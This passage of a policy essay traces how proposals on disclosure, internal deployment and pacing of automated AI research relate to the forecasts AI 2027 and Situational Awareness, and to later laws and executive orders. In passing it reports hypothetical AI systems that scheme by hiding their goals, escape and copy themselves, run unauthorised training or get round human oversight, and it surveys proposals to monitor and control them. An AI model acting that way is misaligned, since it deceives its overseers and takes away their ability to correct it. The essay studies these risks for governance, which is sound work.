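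Ball and Kokotajlo did agree that the public knew too little. The leading companies rarely published their research any more, and citizens could not sensibly debate rules for systems they had never heard of. They thought a company could conceivably build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret, with perhaps only "the upper echelon of the American government" aware of it outside the company. *AI 2027* describes a similar situation, in which only 250 people know about Agent-2.

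They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

1. When a lab first observes a major new capability, the public should learn that the capability exists, though not how the lab achieved it.
2. Companies should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users can tell intended behaviour from a fault.
3. Companies should publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact trade secrets and would not need a regulator's approval.
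4. Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks should have legal protection, with the wording in SB 1047 as a starting point.

The capability disclosure would do the most to close the gap that the forecasts describe, because it depends on what a lab has observed rather than what it plans to sell. Under it, OpenBrain would have had to reveal in January 2027 that it had a model that might escape and copy itself. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company, but their list of leading developers has only four companies, so outsiders would often guess correctly.

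The weak point is that each lab defines what counts as a major capability in its own safety plan. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic judged itself to be just short of a threshold for automated research that it had set. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted outside scientists to provide criticism, but they can do so only if the redactions leave them enough to criticise.

The proposal doesn't mention *Situational Awareness*, which came out four months earlier, and its advice is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's, since he wanted labs to publish nothing important. It does show that Kokotajlo held this policy view before his team published *AI 2027*, a story that illustrates it. *AI 2027* refers readers who want recommendations to an opinion article on transparency, probably this one. If a later bill requires companies to disclose internal capabilities, its drafters could have taken the idea from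 the proposal without reading the scenario.

In January 2025, METR argued against relying on pre-release tests, an approach its own earlier work had followed. It wanted labs to forecast their next models' abilities and not to develop models that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, it said, labs should test for dangerous abilities before staff began using a model widely. They should also monitor internal use, secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones, and protect whistleblowers.

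METR argues, in part, that a company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off the market, and misuse inside the company by stopping staff from using it. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model. A rule that began with internal use would therefore still start too late to prevent theft.

METR was more willing than Ball and Kokotajlo to delay public disclosure. It compared a dangerous capability to a newly discovered software flaw, which researchers don't necessarily announce immediately. But it thought the public could benefit from knowing even about abilities that companies withhold. For example, people can be suitably suspicious of photographs if they know that an unrestricted image generator can make a convincing one of anything.

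Automated AI research is only a small part of METR's argument. METR lists it as one of two abilities that would justify strict security, along with building advanced biological weapons. METR doesn't mention *Situational Awareness*, and its argument would hold even if AI never sped up research.

### Apollo's primer

Stix and colleagues published *AI Behind Closed Doors* through Apollo Research on April 17, 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They called the governance of systems inside AI companies a "critical blind spot" and described their report as the first of its kind. METR had made the central point in a short article three months earlier, but the report was much broader and included a review of existing law and lessons from other industries.

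Under their definition, a system is internally deployed if the developer's staff have access to it, for any purpose, and nobody outside the developer does. Agent-1 in *AI 2027* would therefore stop counting in early 2026, when OpenBrain starts selling it.

One of the two dangers the primer concentrates on is that a company might use a misaligned system for AI research. Such a system could have access to model weights and training pipelines, which no customer has, and could use that access to influence later models. As it took over more of the work, people would check less of it and be less likely to notice its influence.

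The other danger is that a company could accumulate enormous power without anyone outside noticing, even if its AI systems aren't misaligned. Davidson and colleagues warned about a similar danger, exclusive access to advanced AI, in *AI-Enabled Coups* that month.

Stix and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Companies should test whether a system is scheming, which means hiding its real goals from its makers, and should have ways to keep such a system under control.
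- They should set rules on who may use internal systems, and for what.
- They should create bodies to oversee internal deployment.
- They should share important information with selected outsiders.
- They should work with governments on plans for a disaster.

These measures would help only if companies chose the outsiders and overseers well. OpenBrain partly follows the fourth recommendation by briefing executive branch officials, but Congress still learns nothing.

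The primer cites *AI 2027* in a footnote for a date of June 2027, but its main forecasts come from leaders of AI companies, who expected AI to match or surpass human abilities by about 2030. This was a sensible choice for a report addressed to policymakers, because a company's lobbyist can dismiss a scenario as fiction more easily than a prediction by the company's own chief executive.

The publication of *AI 2027* can't have prompted the primer, because two weeks is too short to plan and write a report of this scope, though long enough to add a footnote. Some of the primer's authors might have seen drafts of the scenario, but they had other ways to pick up the same ideas. Stix, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, Joshua Clymer and Kokotajlo all helped write *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Having already worked together on a paper about deceptive AI,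 they would probably have had similar worries in April 2025 even if none of them had published a scenario.

Apollo Research later applied the question to European law in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum that singles out autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal system.

### A red line drawn in Beijing

Also in April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed safeguards for labs that automate their own research. The paper traces the idea to a March 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing, three months before *Situational Awareness*. The scientists called for a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

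At the House hearing described in the previous section, Mark Beall told Representative Moran that danger starts once a system can build itself and its successors. His answer resembled the Beijing statement at least as closely as it resembled *AI 2027*, but nothing in the transcript shows that he took it from either.

The Beijing scientists had not worked out what meaningful approval would involve, so 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government met for a two-day workshop to do so. Researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Western organisations co-wrote the resulting paper. The paper, by Clymer and colleagues, cites Apollo's primer, METR's measurements and Forethought's work on the intelligence explosion, but neither of the two famous forecasts.

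They define two thresholds. At Threshold One, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A lab has reached it when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the lab's staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and they should not let AI systems judge the evidence for safety without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The lab should also be able to detect an agent misusing its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

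The definition is much easier to meet than its name suggests. If research output is proportional to the number of staff, laying off half of them halves output. Giving up an AI that has doubled everyone's productivity would also halve it. So any AI that more than doubles productivity meets the definition, even if people still do much of the work.

By that standard, Anthropic had probably crossed Threshold One by November 2026. METR's central estimate of the company's progress implies that AI was making its researchers several times as productive. Even the lowest estimate that METR said wouldn't surprise it implies that AI had slightly more than doubled their productivity. If so, the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues called a bare minimum would already be due at Anthropic.

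Threshold Two is closer to an intelligence explosion. AI agents reach it when they could improve enough within about a year to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By that point, developers should promptly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk, including risks from internal systems. They should also be able to stop spies, insiders and the AI itself from stealing the software.

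Clymer and colleagues argue that disclosure is needed because, as of April 2025, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track what labs used internally. The paper suggests continuous tests of internal models, interviews with technical staff, and perhaps new legal powers to intervene quickly. *AI 2027* dramatizes the same gap in its story of OpenBrain's promise to Britain. Anyone who followed the institutes could have noticed the gap, so its appearance in both works is weak evidence that either team copied the other.

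The paper treats both routes to rapid improvement as speculative and says labs may never cross Threshold Two. It is more confident about the near term, projecting from METR's trend that by early 2027 agents might handle software tasks that take a person a full 40-hour working week. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, and at the pace METR then measured they would reach 40 hours in about two months. That projection has done better than most dated predictions in *AI 2027*, partly because it extends a measured trend by less than two years and makes no assumptions about what happens afterwards.

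### From imagined models to a real one

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, addressed security in 2025 in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney. They note that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them. They argue that these systems may be far ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to foreign governments, and that the industry's security is probably too weak to prevent those governments from stealing them.

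A notice in IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* for a companion article, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describes hidden systems as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. Aschenbrenner would agree, and this is the closest any of these papers comes to his position. But the article proposes "lightweight interventions", whereas he wanted the government to move the leading researchers to a secure site.

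Delaney returned to the subject in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In 2025, researchers who wanted to show that a lab might use a dangerous model before anyone else knew about it had to rely on an argument or a story. A year later, they could cite the company's own documents about a real case and no longer needed the scenario to make that point.

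Charnock and colleagues go into the most detail about what companies should report. They sort the questions into four categories: what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and how the company governs them. One question is whether models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Another is roughly how many employees have access. Because answering everything would be a burden, they pick out four questions that they think offer large benefits at small cost:

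- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about abilities is directly about the gap between internal and public models. Answers to the question about expert review would show how much of the job people still control, which Clymer and colleagues also wanted to know. But none of the four questions covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, so a lab could answer all of them fully without revealing the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

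The longer list comes closer because it includes scores on tests of AI research skills and the share of internal computing power that goes to these models. Charnock and colleagues are wary of making the computing figure public because competitors who saw a rival shifting chips to internal research might rush to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

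They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. As research speeds up, a 90-day-old report leaves outsiders further behind, so the trigger for an early report could become more important than the schedule. Charnock and colleagues describe a useful trigger suggested by Delaney and colleagues, under which a company should update its report whenever something undermines its published safety case. The larger the increase in capability or risk since the last report, the more detailed the new one should be. This approach would also work for a model that changes every day and never reaches a finished version.

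Reports are hard to verify. A company can give readers too much confidence without writing anything false, as the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report showed. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that a company has little incentive to mislead because it would leave a written record, though they acknowledge that it could understate its risks.

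The disclosure paper's reference list includes METR's 2025 argument, Apollo's primer, the IAPS report and many documents from the companies, but neither *AI 2027* nor *Situational Awareness*. The paper does draw on *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report on automated AI research whose authors include Acharya and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Larsen may have influenced the disclosure paper through that report, but only as one of its fourteen authors.

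### What the researchers kept and what they dropped

The table compares six of these publications with the five claims that Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team share.

| Publication | AI research automated early | Progress speeds up greatly | Strongest systems used inside first | Public and government learn late | Rivalry and theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, October 2024 | Not argued | Not argued | Possible, in secret | Central concern | Not argued |
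| METR, January 2025 | Mentioned as possible | Not argued | Yes | Yes | Theft only |
| Stix and colleagues, April 2025 | Yes | Treated as a danger | Central concern | Yes | Not one of its two main dangers |
| Clymer and colleagues, April 2025 | A live possibility | Possible, but may never happen | Yes | Yes, for governments | Theft, and commercial pressure |
| Acharya and Delaney, 2025 | Internal systems may be ahead in it | Absent from the summary | Central concern | Implied | Theft, including by states |
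| Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | Already under way | Treated as a danger | Yes, including models also on sale | Central concern | Theft, and a risk that disclosure speeds up the race |

Internal use and late public knowledge appear in nearly every row. Both forecasts depend on the claim that progress will speed up greatly, but that claim has the weakest support. Researchers could leave it unresolved because their recommendations barely depend on it. For example, a lab should know whether one of its agents has started an unauthorised training run, however fast research is going.

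Clymer and colleagues also replace the fixed dates with capability thresholds, so their advice doesn't become wrong if automation arrives in 2030. But a threshold gives legislators no deadline. The paper partly makes up for this by warning that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A lab that started in April 2025 would therefore have been ready only after April 2027, a timeline almost as urgent as anything in *AI 2027*.

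None of the recommendations depends on the risk of human extinction. In Clymer's February 2025 story, only a small number of people survive, but the paper he led two months later uses tens of millions of deaths as its measure of catastrophe. That number is large enough to justify the safeguards, and 20 workshop participants from several countries were more likely to agree on it than on extinction. A sceptical official would probably also find it easier to believe that an AI agent might sabotage an experiment than that it might kill everyone.

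The policy researchers differ most from Aschenbrenner in not proposing a government project. They agree with him that labs need much better security, but want companies to stay separate and answer to outsiders. They handle the conflict between secrecy and disclosure mainly by proposing that the public get a summary and governments or evaluators get the details. This compromise is reasonable as long as those who get the details are willing to act on them. The executive branch in *AI 2027* is not, so the public summary may matter more than the details.

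*AI 2027* may have influenced researchers who didn't cite it, but several of the policy ideas came before it. By the end of January 2025, Ball, Kokotajlo and METR had already proposed early disclosure, publication of safety arguments, testing before wide internal use, and whistleblower protection. Later papers made these ideas more precise, and *AI 2027* probably gave them a larger audience.

### Measures that both sides accept

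In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* and their best-known critics published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They begin by noting that both works had found far more readers than their authors expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan still expected gradual economic growth.

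The agreement was somewhat surprising, because earlier that year Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two positions was hard to find. In the joint statement, the two sides agree about what to do but still disagree about what will happen, so it isn't really a middle ground.

An AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and colleagues' statement lists the measures:

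- keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own
- require developers to be transparent
- have independent auditors check them
- build up governments' ability to track AI
- prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems without anyone watching
- help useful AI spread through the economy

The abstract is less reliable on the forecasts. According to the abstract, all the authors predict that AI will keep failing at routine tasks until at least 2029, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's views. The original probably described this as possible without predicting it. The policy list is more believable because it fits what both sides had recommended elsewhere.

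Each side can support these measures for its own reasons. If Kokotajlo is right, governments will need auditors and technical staff in place before research speeds up, because they won't have time to hire them afterwards. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same people will still be useful for investigating accidents and misuse, and a ban on unmonitored self-improvement will do little harm because labs will be doing little of it. An emergency project to beat China to superintelligence would not suit both sides, since it would waste a fortune if superintelligence were decades away.

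The test is limited because five people who set out to find common ground were bound to find some, and broad words such as "transparency" make agreement easier. Charnock and colleagues needed a long list of questions to make that word specific enough for a company to act on, and two people who both favour transparency could still disagree about most of them. The statement also shows that a shared recommendation is weak evidence of influence. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the forecast in *AI 2027* and still wanted companies to be open and auditors to check them, so a legislator who wants the same things might not believe it either.

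## What laws and official plans took from them

Laws and official plans rarely cite essays, so evidence that a forecast influenced them has to come from their wording, their dates and their drafters' statements. A matching phrase alone is weak evidence, because many earlier texts contained the same ideas. The evidence is moderate if the two texts share unusual details and the forecast came out shortly before the law or plan. It would be strong only if a drafter credited the forecast, and no drafter of the texts discussed here is known to have done so.

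### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published the report on November 19, 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

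The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the military's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The proposal matches the fifth shared claim, that rivalry pushes everyone to hurry. The table compares it with the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

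| Feature | Aschenbrenner's Project | The commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence | AGI |
| Government's role | Defence contracts or a joint venture | Multiyear contracts |
| The labs | Merge more or less voluntarily | No merger proposed |
| Money | Trillions of dollars | No amount |
| Date | Under way by 2027 or 2028 | None |
| Security | Secure site, vetted and monitored staff | Not mentioned |
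| Reason for urgency | An intelligence explosion, with China close behind | China |

The most specific similarity is in the contracts. In Situational Awareness, the labs work with the Pentagon much as defence contractors do. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that it would need "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had worked the same way. Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would soon ask whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project".

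Kuiken's interview is the best evidence of where the recommendation came from, and it doesn't mention Aschenbrenner. Kuiken recalled telling the other commissioners, when he "put this idea on the table", that they should expect China to surprise them and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Tong of Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Neither reason requires an intelligence explosion. Axios published an edited excerpt of the interview, so Kuiken may have said more about his sources.

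People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" brought the idea to a wider audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to set up and secure such a programme. Kuiken could have heard the idea from someone in those discussions, or from someone who had read the manifesto.

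The commission's report doesn't read like the work of people who had studied *Situational Awareness* closely. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending the race. He also found several mentions of a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as an AI model. The report's definition of AGI is confused too, since it covers systems that are only as good as people but also requires them to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Whoever made these mistakes may have had nothing to do with Kuiken's proposal, so the mistakes are only slight evidence against a link between the proposal and *Situational Awareness*.

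Lovely mainly objects to the premise that China was "racing towards AGI", as Helberg told Reuters. Lovely found no evidence for this in the commission's report. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, but Lovely considers that an ordinary industrial target. He compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead but the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles against dozens of American ones. Lovely doesn't claim that China had no AGI programme, but a commission that asks for a wartime effort should show why it thinks there is a race.

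There is moderate evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced the recommendation. The timing, the historical comparison and the contracts all fit, but Kuiken gave his own reasons and the idea was already circulating.

Congress has not created the programme. Dubach found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the administration had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. The November 2025 order that launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI.

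### A memorandum on AI that builds AI

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) told the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their public release, if the developers agreed. Testers would check for capabilities including hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour without human direction. They would also check whether the models could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

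This is close to the first shared claim, that AI will automate AI research, but narrower. A model that doubled the speed of ordinary AI research without producing anything on the list would not count. The tests would also come before public release, which is too late to catch a problem with internal use.

President Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, so *AI 2027* can't have influenced it. *Situational Awareness* had been out for almost five months, but the case that it influenced this phrase is weak, because Biden had ordered officials to prepare the memorandum a year before he signed it, and safety researchers had worried about automated AI research for years.

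The case for influence is slightly better for the passages on espionage. The memorandum directs officials who review foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets about AI, including "algorithmic improvements". Aschenbrenner had warned that summer about the theft of this kind of secret. But counterintelligence officials have protected companies' trade secrets for decades and could have extended that protection to AI without his help.

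President Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed it as outdated. The replacement's public text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no equivalent to the phrase about models that build other models, though its classified annex might have one.

The new memorandum uses "capability gap" to mean that soldiers and intelligence analysts have worse AI than the public, and it tells agencies to buy the most advanced models faster. The forecasts describe a different gap, in which a company's own staff have better AI than either the public or the government. Faster purchasing would do little to close that gap because agencies can only buy what companies are willing to sell.

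The security measures are closer to what Aschenbrenner wanted. The memorandum requires agencies to develop partnerships with companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, improving the protection of data centres, and giving the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. But the memorandum covers only "willing" companies, whereas Aschenbrenner thought the government would have to impose much of this. The only threat it names is distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Guards and vetting would not stop this, because a rival can do it through an ordinary customer account. The case for influence is weak here too, since officials had many other sources after two years of news about AI and espionage.

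### Laws that mention internal use

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, most closely matches the third shared claim, that companies use their strongest systems internally first. A large developer must publish a plan for managing risks, including "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The plan must cover the possibility that a model gets round human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

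Under this law, OpenBrain would have had to tell California something about Agent-2 by about April 2027, even though it never intended to sell the model. In *AI 2027*, Congress learns of the danger about six months later. But OpenBrain would write the assessment itself and send only a summary, which the state would not have to release under its public records law. The summaries are quarterly, and at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can handle nearly doubles in three months.

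SB 53's definition of a frontier model is a bigger problem. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figures include all later training, the duty to report on internal use doesn't apply to those models. The legislature evidently expected the most capable models to need the most computing power. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake in its computing forecast. From January 2027, state officials must review the definition every year.

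New York's RAISE Act now follows the Californian law closely, with two main differences. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and an office within New York's financial regulator oversees them.

Both laws came after *AI 2027*, but their internal-use provisions more likely came from policy research. METR had argued for rules on internal use in January 2025, and Apollo Research had published a long report on the subject in April. SB 53 also requires companies to publish safety plans and protects whistleblowers, as Ball and Kokotajlo had recommended in 2024. But they had taken their suggested whistleblower wording from SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The case for influence is moderate for the policy papers and weak for *AI 2027*.

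The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the first claim. Companies that sign the code agree to consider how people might lose control of a model, including through AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. The EU had identified this danger before either forecast appeared. The introduction to its AI Act, which member governments approved in May 2024, mentions the risk of models "training other models". The case that the forecasts influenced the code is weak, though they may have persuaded some of its drafters to take the risk more seriously.

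Under the code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Act's legal duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market. According to the Act's introduction, these duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenBrain could argue that Agent-2 qualifies because it only does research. A regulator could reply that research on the next product is essential to that product. Which reading prevails might determine whether Europe learns about such a model at all. The EU is stricter than California on computing power, presuming that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

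### Thirty days before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models. A company could give the government access up to 30 days before it planned to share a model with other "trusted partners". The order rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence.

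The 30 days count back from a planned release to someone outside the company. On a plain reading, a model that the company never plans to release has no such date, so the access period never begins. OpenBrain could join the framework and keep all its commitments without mentioning Agent-2, just as it keeps its promise to Britain. The order allows developers to ask whether "model(s) under development" are capable enough to qualify, so a company could voluntarily bring an internal model to the government's attention.

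The order also covers only models that are good at hacking, which the director of the National Security Agency determines with a classified test. Agent-2 is good at hacking, so it would probably qualify. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not, although the forecasters would be much more worried about it.

For models that do reach outsiders, the government's wait for access may be short. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced it 42 days later. If the order had been in force and outside partners had first received the model on the day of the announcement, the government could have had access from March 8, after 12 days of internal use. But if a company used a model internally for a year before sharing it, the government would wait about eleven months.

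Mythos seems to have been the main cause of the order. The Center for American Progress reports that the model's hacking abilities triggered it, and the order's contents fit that explanation. Besides the framework, the order sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to AI security tools. It has no provision on automated research, and the case that the forecasts influenced it is weak.

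The government soon went beyond the voluntary framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress described it similarly. Officials may therefore be able to act against a model outside the framework, but only if they know it exists. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have shown officials any purely internal models under it.

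### Calls to pace automated research

None of these laws and orders is designed to limit the speed of AI research, although the second shared claim is that automation will greatly increase it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked for AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

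The request resembles *AI 2027* more closely than any of the official texts do, and many of the signatories had probably read the scenario. But they also worked at companies where AI was already writing most of the code and doing a growing share of the research, so they had reason to worry even without reading it. The case that the scenario influenced the request is moderate, because it may have helped staff at different companies describe the danger in the same way.

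Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This waiting period goes further than SB 53 because it would restrict internal use as well as require companies to report on it. It would matter most when research was moving fastest. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 arrives only about two months after Agent-2, so a 60-day wait would have kept Agent-2 from doing much to build its successor. But OpenBrain improves Agent-2 a little every day, and no single update makes it "much stronger". To prevent a company from avoiding the rule by improving its model in small steps, the law would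 have to compare each version with the last one that completed a wait.

Anthropic is applying a milder version to itself. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals don't have to wait. The estimate comes from a model, but it suggests that a lab acting alone can gain very little time by postponing one training run, which is a good argument for binding all the labs.

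Amodei's proposal matches the second and third shared claims, but it is hard to judge how much the forecasts influenced it, and the case that they did is weak. Amodei had described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" before *AI 2027* came out, and had access to Anthropic's own measurements of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects established companies from competitors.

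In the same month, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

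The phrase "intelligence explosion" matches the second shared claim, but it dates back to I. J. Good in 1965, so the case for influence is weak. Concern about AI safety in Beijing also predates *AI 2027*. Obsolete quotes Sheehan describing a party document from July 2024, nine months before the forecast, as the clearest sign until then that such worries had reached the top leadership.

The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders can't imagine losing control of AI, which matters for any proposal that depends on their cooperation. But it is only a journal essay and doesn't commit China to anything.

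### AI 2040

In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team proposed a policy for governments in a new scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which had taken up most of their time for a year. They call the policy Plan A, and the subtitle describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

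The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but tries to predict what would happen if they did. They call this test scenario scrutiny. They believe anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds, because the attempt tends to expose steps that don't work and side effects that nobody mentioned. They think few people in AI policy do this because it is likely to embarrass their own side.

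Plan A has three main parts:

- All AI research becomes public. Kokotajlo told Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.
- The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together.
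- The powers deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power if the agreement broke down.

Plan A is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's proposal. He wanted labs to hide their algorithms so that the United States could keep its lead, while the AI Futures Project wants them to publish so that nobody has much of a lead. He warned in a footnote that states would have an incentive to disable each other's computing clusters, but Plan A relies on that threat to keep the peace. Publishing everything would also largely close the internal–public gap, since outsiders would know what each company had built even if they couldn't run it.

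Openness would also let a government that wanted to cheat use the published research in a secret data centre, so it would start with the same knowledge as everyone else. The plan therefore depends heavily on finding hidden computing power, and the team published separate supplements on verification and covert projects. Publishing the algorithms would be fairly safe if inspectors could reliably find every large cluster, but otherwise Plan A would help a cheating government more than secrecy would.

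In the story, American leaders come to see AI by 2028 as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China. Csaba Tóth, a reader of the announcement, objected that most politicians seem to him to regard AI and China as separate issues. He also asked why the government doesn't take over the companies. It has legal powers such as the Defense Production Act, and candidates competing to sound tough on an unpopular industry would find a takeover easier to explain than a treaty. Tóth doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

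This is a serious gap in a plan whose writers say they tested it by working through the details. They had considered the legal power before, since the President uses the Defense Production Act in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project has not come true so far, but it shows that people who took superintelligence seriously were familiar with the idea of a government takeover.

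The agreement's 2029 date already looks late, because the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows progress. A company would then have automated its research about two years before the agreement was signed. The team wrote that it wanted something like Plan A soon because it didn't know how much time remained, so the new forecast makes the plan more urgent.

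No government has adopted Plan A. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and the *Qiushi* essay was a warning rather than an offer to negotiate. The letter from AI company staff came closest to the plan, because governments would need tools for pacing AI development before they could verify a slowdown. Kokotajlo's advice to the Senate in September was much easier to follow, because Congress would not need China's agreement to require more transparency and limit the computing power that labs use to automate research.
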